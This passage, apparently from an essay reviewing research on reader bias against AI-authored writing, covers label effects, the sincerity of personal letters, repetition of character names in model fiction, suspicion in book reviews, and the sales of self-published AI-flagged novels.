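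The labels shifted the models' choices 2.5 times as much as they shifted people's. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up a human bias from their training text. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses a model to compare human and AI writing should hide each text's source from the model.

### Prejudice, or a reasonable thing to care about

Some of this looks like plain prejudice. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025), raters couldn't distinguish human from AI versions of rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive texts. When the texts were labelled, raters favoured the ones labelled as human by more than 30%, even when the labels were false. Hardly anyone reads a news summary for its author's sincerity, though a reader might reasonably worry that an AI summary contains invented facts.

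Readers also justify their judgments with reasons that the text doesn't support. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) gave 261 Japanese readers texts written by GPT-4o. After the readers had rated the supposed author, the researchers told them that a certain percentage of the text came from an AI and highlighted randomly chosen sentences as the AI's. One reader thought that the AI had handled the technical side and the human the emotional side. Another praised the AI's editing for making the sentences shorter. In 132 of 929 comments, readers complained of a mechanical or awkward style. They may have noticed a real fault on a second look, since an AI had written everything, but the highlighted sentences were no more mechanical than the others.

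The opposite view is that readers value authorship itself, and are right to. Trust, warmth and liking fell most for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a letter to a friend in hospital. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology on hearing that an AI had supplied 10% of it. That doubt seems fair, because an apology should show that someone has thought about what they did, and a letter that took ten seconds to request is weak evidence of this, however well it reads. Another 103 comments concerned a lack of effort, and about three quarters of them came from readers who had been told that AI supplied at least half of the text.

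Raj and colleagues' data also appear to support this view. Whenever they measured how authentic a text seemed, the difference in authenticity statistically accounted for the whole penalty. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a reader who learns that a machine wrote a poem about regret will call the poem less authentic almost by definition, and may lower every other score at the same time.

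Some qualities that readers judge, such as sincerity, depend on the author. Predictability doesn't, yet readers in an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found the same story more predictable when they thought an AI had written it. A false label didn't make the prize-winning stories worse either. So a reader who rates a story's craft lower because of the label is making a mistake about the text, but a reader who rates its effort or sincerity lower may be right. A single rating of "quality" or "appeal" probably mixes both kinds of judgement.

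A simple concern for effort does not easily explain the collaboration result. A person who uses an AI presumably does more of the work than one who leaves everything to it, so readers should have deducted less for collaboration. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, readers did deduct less when the AI's share was smaller, perhaps because they saw an exact percentage and could tell how much the human had done.

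### When a flaw counts in a text's favour

If readers care about the person behind a text, a flaw can be worth something to them as evidence. Suppose someone receives a letter of condolence with an oddly built sentence in it. Half of such letters come from an AI assistant, and a sentence like this occurs in 20% of the letters people write themselves and in 2% of the assistant's. (All these figures are made up.) The probability that the friend wrote the letter is then

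0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Without the odd sentence, the reader could only have guessed at 50%. The sentence is no better written than before, but it now gives the reader more evidence of the friend's trouble in writing the letter. A misspelling in a tax guide has no such benefit because readers don't need the guide to be heartfelt.

This evidence becomes weaker once people imitate it. If they ask their assistants for a few clumsy sentences, and the 2% rises to 10%, the probability falls to 67%. A reference to something only the two friends know would be harder to fake than a clumsy sentence. Low temperature and preference tuning can harm a personal letter in a way they don't harm a story read blind, because the deviations they remove may show the recipient that a person wrote it.

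### Paying to read on

People who rate a text lower don't necessarily avoid it. Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read a story by GPT-4 about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The offers were binding, so readers who exaggerated could have to give up the money or do the typing.

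The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. The money and time readers offered differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and readers spent about as long on the story whether or not it had the label. More than a third of the readers said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the gap in ratings was 0.5 standard deviations, but the gap in payment was still close to zero.

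Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may not show up in what people do. Their experiment rules out a large effect on payment but could have missed a small one. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the rating should lower the offer by only about 1.3 cents. If the offers had a standard deviation of 15 cents, this would be an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, and the experiment could exclude only effects above 0.18. The readers were also halfway through the story and may have wanted to know what happened next, unlike someone in a bookshop who sees the label before starting to read.

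### One story and the next hundred

In most of these experiments, each reader sees very few texts, a limit that better labels wouldn't remove. A story can win a blind comparison and still be much like the next hundred stories from the same model, as we would expect after mode collapse.

Character names make this easy to measure. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. For each model, they calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random have the same name:

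repetition = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of named characters, c is the number who share a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven each have a unique name, the result is 6/90, or 6.7%. With ordinary prompts, the models averaged 7.3%. A typical model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

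A reader of one story has no reason to object to a heroine named Elara. But if a model gives 22% of its heroines the same name, someone who reads ten of its stories, with one heroine each, has a 68% chance of seeing that name at least twice.

The models' favourite names do not simply reflect how common those names are among people. In French, the models called 16.6% of characters Leo, a name that accounts for 0.7% of births. None of the favourite English names was among the 100 most popular in American birth records. Names in fiction differ from names on birth certificates, but this still suggests that a model's output can be repetitive without being typical of what people write. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that traced one such habit, stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model. A habit like that comes from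 imitating a narrow set of examples and need not involve raters' taste for the familiar.

Banning a model's favourite names mostly produces new favourites. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced the top name's share to 8%, but Gemma began naming characters Hemlock. The models also invented more names, and the share of English names that appear in American birth records dropped from 52% to 20%. A better method had the model write a story with blanks for the names and use verbalized sampling to propose several sets of names, and a program then rejected those that had come up too often. This cut repetition to 0.4%.

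Three people then compared stories in pairs without knowing which method had produced each one. They found the names in the less repetitive story more natural in six comparisons, less natural in two, and equally natural in four. They judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten comparisons that had a winner. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and one of the three judges was an author of the study. The comparison still illustrates the problem, because the new method had removed nearly all the repetition and readers who saw two stories at a time barely noticed.

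A fair test over many stories would have to account for human authors repeating themselves too. Anyone who reads a hundred novels by one person will learn that person's tricks. But a hundred AI stories may come from one model, while human stories usually come from many authors, and several models share some habits.

A little boredom could reverse a blind preference for AI stories. If the first AI story scores 5.3 against 5.0 for a human one, and each further story from the same model loses 0.1, the fourth ties with the human story and the fifth scores lower. The loss per story is a guess, and it could well be zero for someone who reads romances because they follow a pattern.

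### Suspicion in book reviews

Book reviews give some idea of how readers react once they think they know the patterns of AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestselling books on Amazon. Only 4.4% of the reviews accused a book of being AI-generated, but 35.1% of those for books about generative AI did. One reviewer of *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI, saw "ChatGPT's signature grammar" in its dashes and groups of three.

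Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-generated. Dibia thinks "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. Of the 36 accusations with a usable explanation, four relied mainly on poor writing and two on factual errors. So some readers take a book's flaws as a sign that AI wrote it rather than a person.

If readers come to group smooth, balanced paragraphs under "AI writing" and dislike the group, typical prose might lose some of its advantage, much as typical dot patterns did when people associated them with something unpleasant. The smoothest paragraphs may lose the most appeal, including those that people wrote.

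Books suspected of AI use did not sell worse than the others in Dibia's sample. Their median position on their bestseller lists was 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. The most frequently accused book averaged 4.1 stars, although half of the critical reviews collected for it mentioned AI. But the sample contained only bestsellers, so it excluded any book that such reviews had kept off the lists.

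### Sales of self-published novels

The best evidence on what people buy comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They collected 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, ran the full text of each through Pangram, and matched the books to daily sales. None of the books had a disclosure about whether an AI had helped to write it.

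The table covers pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. The last column shows each group's share of sales divided by its share of titles, so a group with average sales per title scores 1.

| Text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.61 |

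Books with a lot of detectable AI text sold about half as many copies per title as books with none. With a stricter cutoff of 50%, the ratio falls further, to 0.53. Readers who spend their own money seem to prefer human books, the reverse of their preference in blind tests.

Price is unlikely to be the reason. The heavily flagged books made up 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue, or about 8% less revenue per copy than the unflagged ones. They sold fewer copies despite being slightly cheaper, although some buyers may take a low price as a bad sign.

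Timing is a more serious problem, because AI books became more common just as the number of competing titles rose sharply. They would have sold less per title even if they had been equally attractive. Chakrabarty and colleagues partly deal with this by ranking books only against others of the same genre and quarter. Roughly 6% of the unflagged books reached the top 5% by sales, compared with under 3% of the heavily flagged ones, so crowding and genre don't explain the whole gap.

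Promotion and reputation may account for much of the rest. The researchers could not observe advertising, Amazon's recommendations or authors' follower counts. A novelist with 10,000 loyal readers will sell a new book on its first day, before anyone has judged the prose, and may have built that following before ChatGPT's release. An author who publishes a novel every fortnight probably spends less on each cover and advertisement. Of the 385 authors who published more AI-heavy books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. Such an author can sell fewer copies of each book and still earn more in total.

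Buyers also decide before they have read the book, based on the cover, the description, the reviews and perhaps a sample. The ratings people leave afterwards are closer to a measure of liking. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* summarises work by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who looked at ratings as well as sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that books whose previews a detector flagged did worse on both. Advertising can't directly explain a low rating. But the people who use AI to write whole novels may be less skilled or less careful than other authors, so we can't infer from the ratings how the same author's book would have been rated without AI.

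The detector may also miss the best AI writing, since an earlier version missed nearly all the fine-tuned excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a newer version, but they would have counted any AI novel it missed as human, and a novel that is hard to identify as AI-written might well sell better than an obvious one.

Readers don't reject all AI books. The share of sales going to books heavily flagged as AI-written rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and one such book sold 80,431 copies in a year. The rise partly reflects the large number of new titles, so it isn't evidence that the average AI novel has become more appealing.

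The successful AI books also complicate the idea that typical language sells. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted phrases of at least five words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that occur in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books and 37.7% in the top 50 without AI, but only 19.1% in novels that won or were nominated for literary prizes. Among the AI-heavy bestsellers, books with more of these phrases earned more. The phrases are rare, so they aren't typical in the sense of a low surprise score, but someone had used them before. Perhaps buyers of genre fiction like a vivid simile and don't mind if it isn't new.

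Book series could better show what readers want after their first AI novel. People who buy the second volume have usually read the first, so their choice depends less on advertising and more on the writing. Researchers could compare the share of readers who continue to the next volume in AI-heavy and unflagged series. They could also track this share in series whose authors began using AI halfway through. If the sameness of AI writing tires readers, the share should fall faster with each volume in the AI-heavy series.
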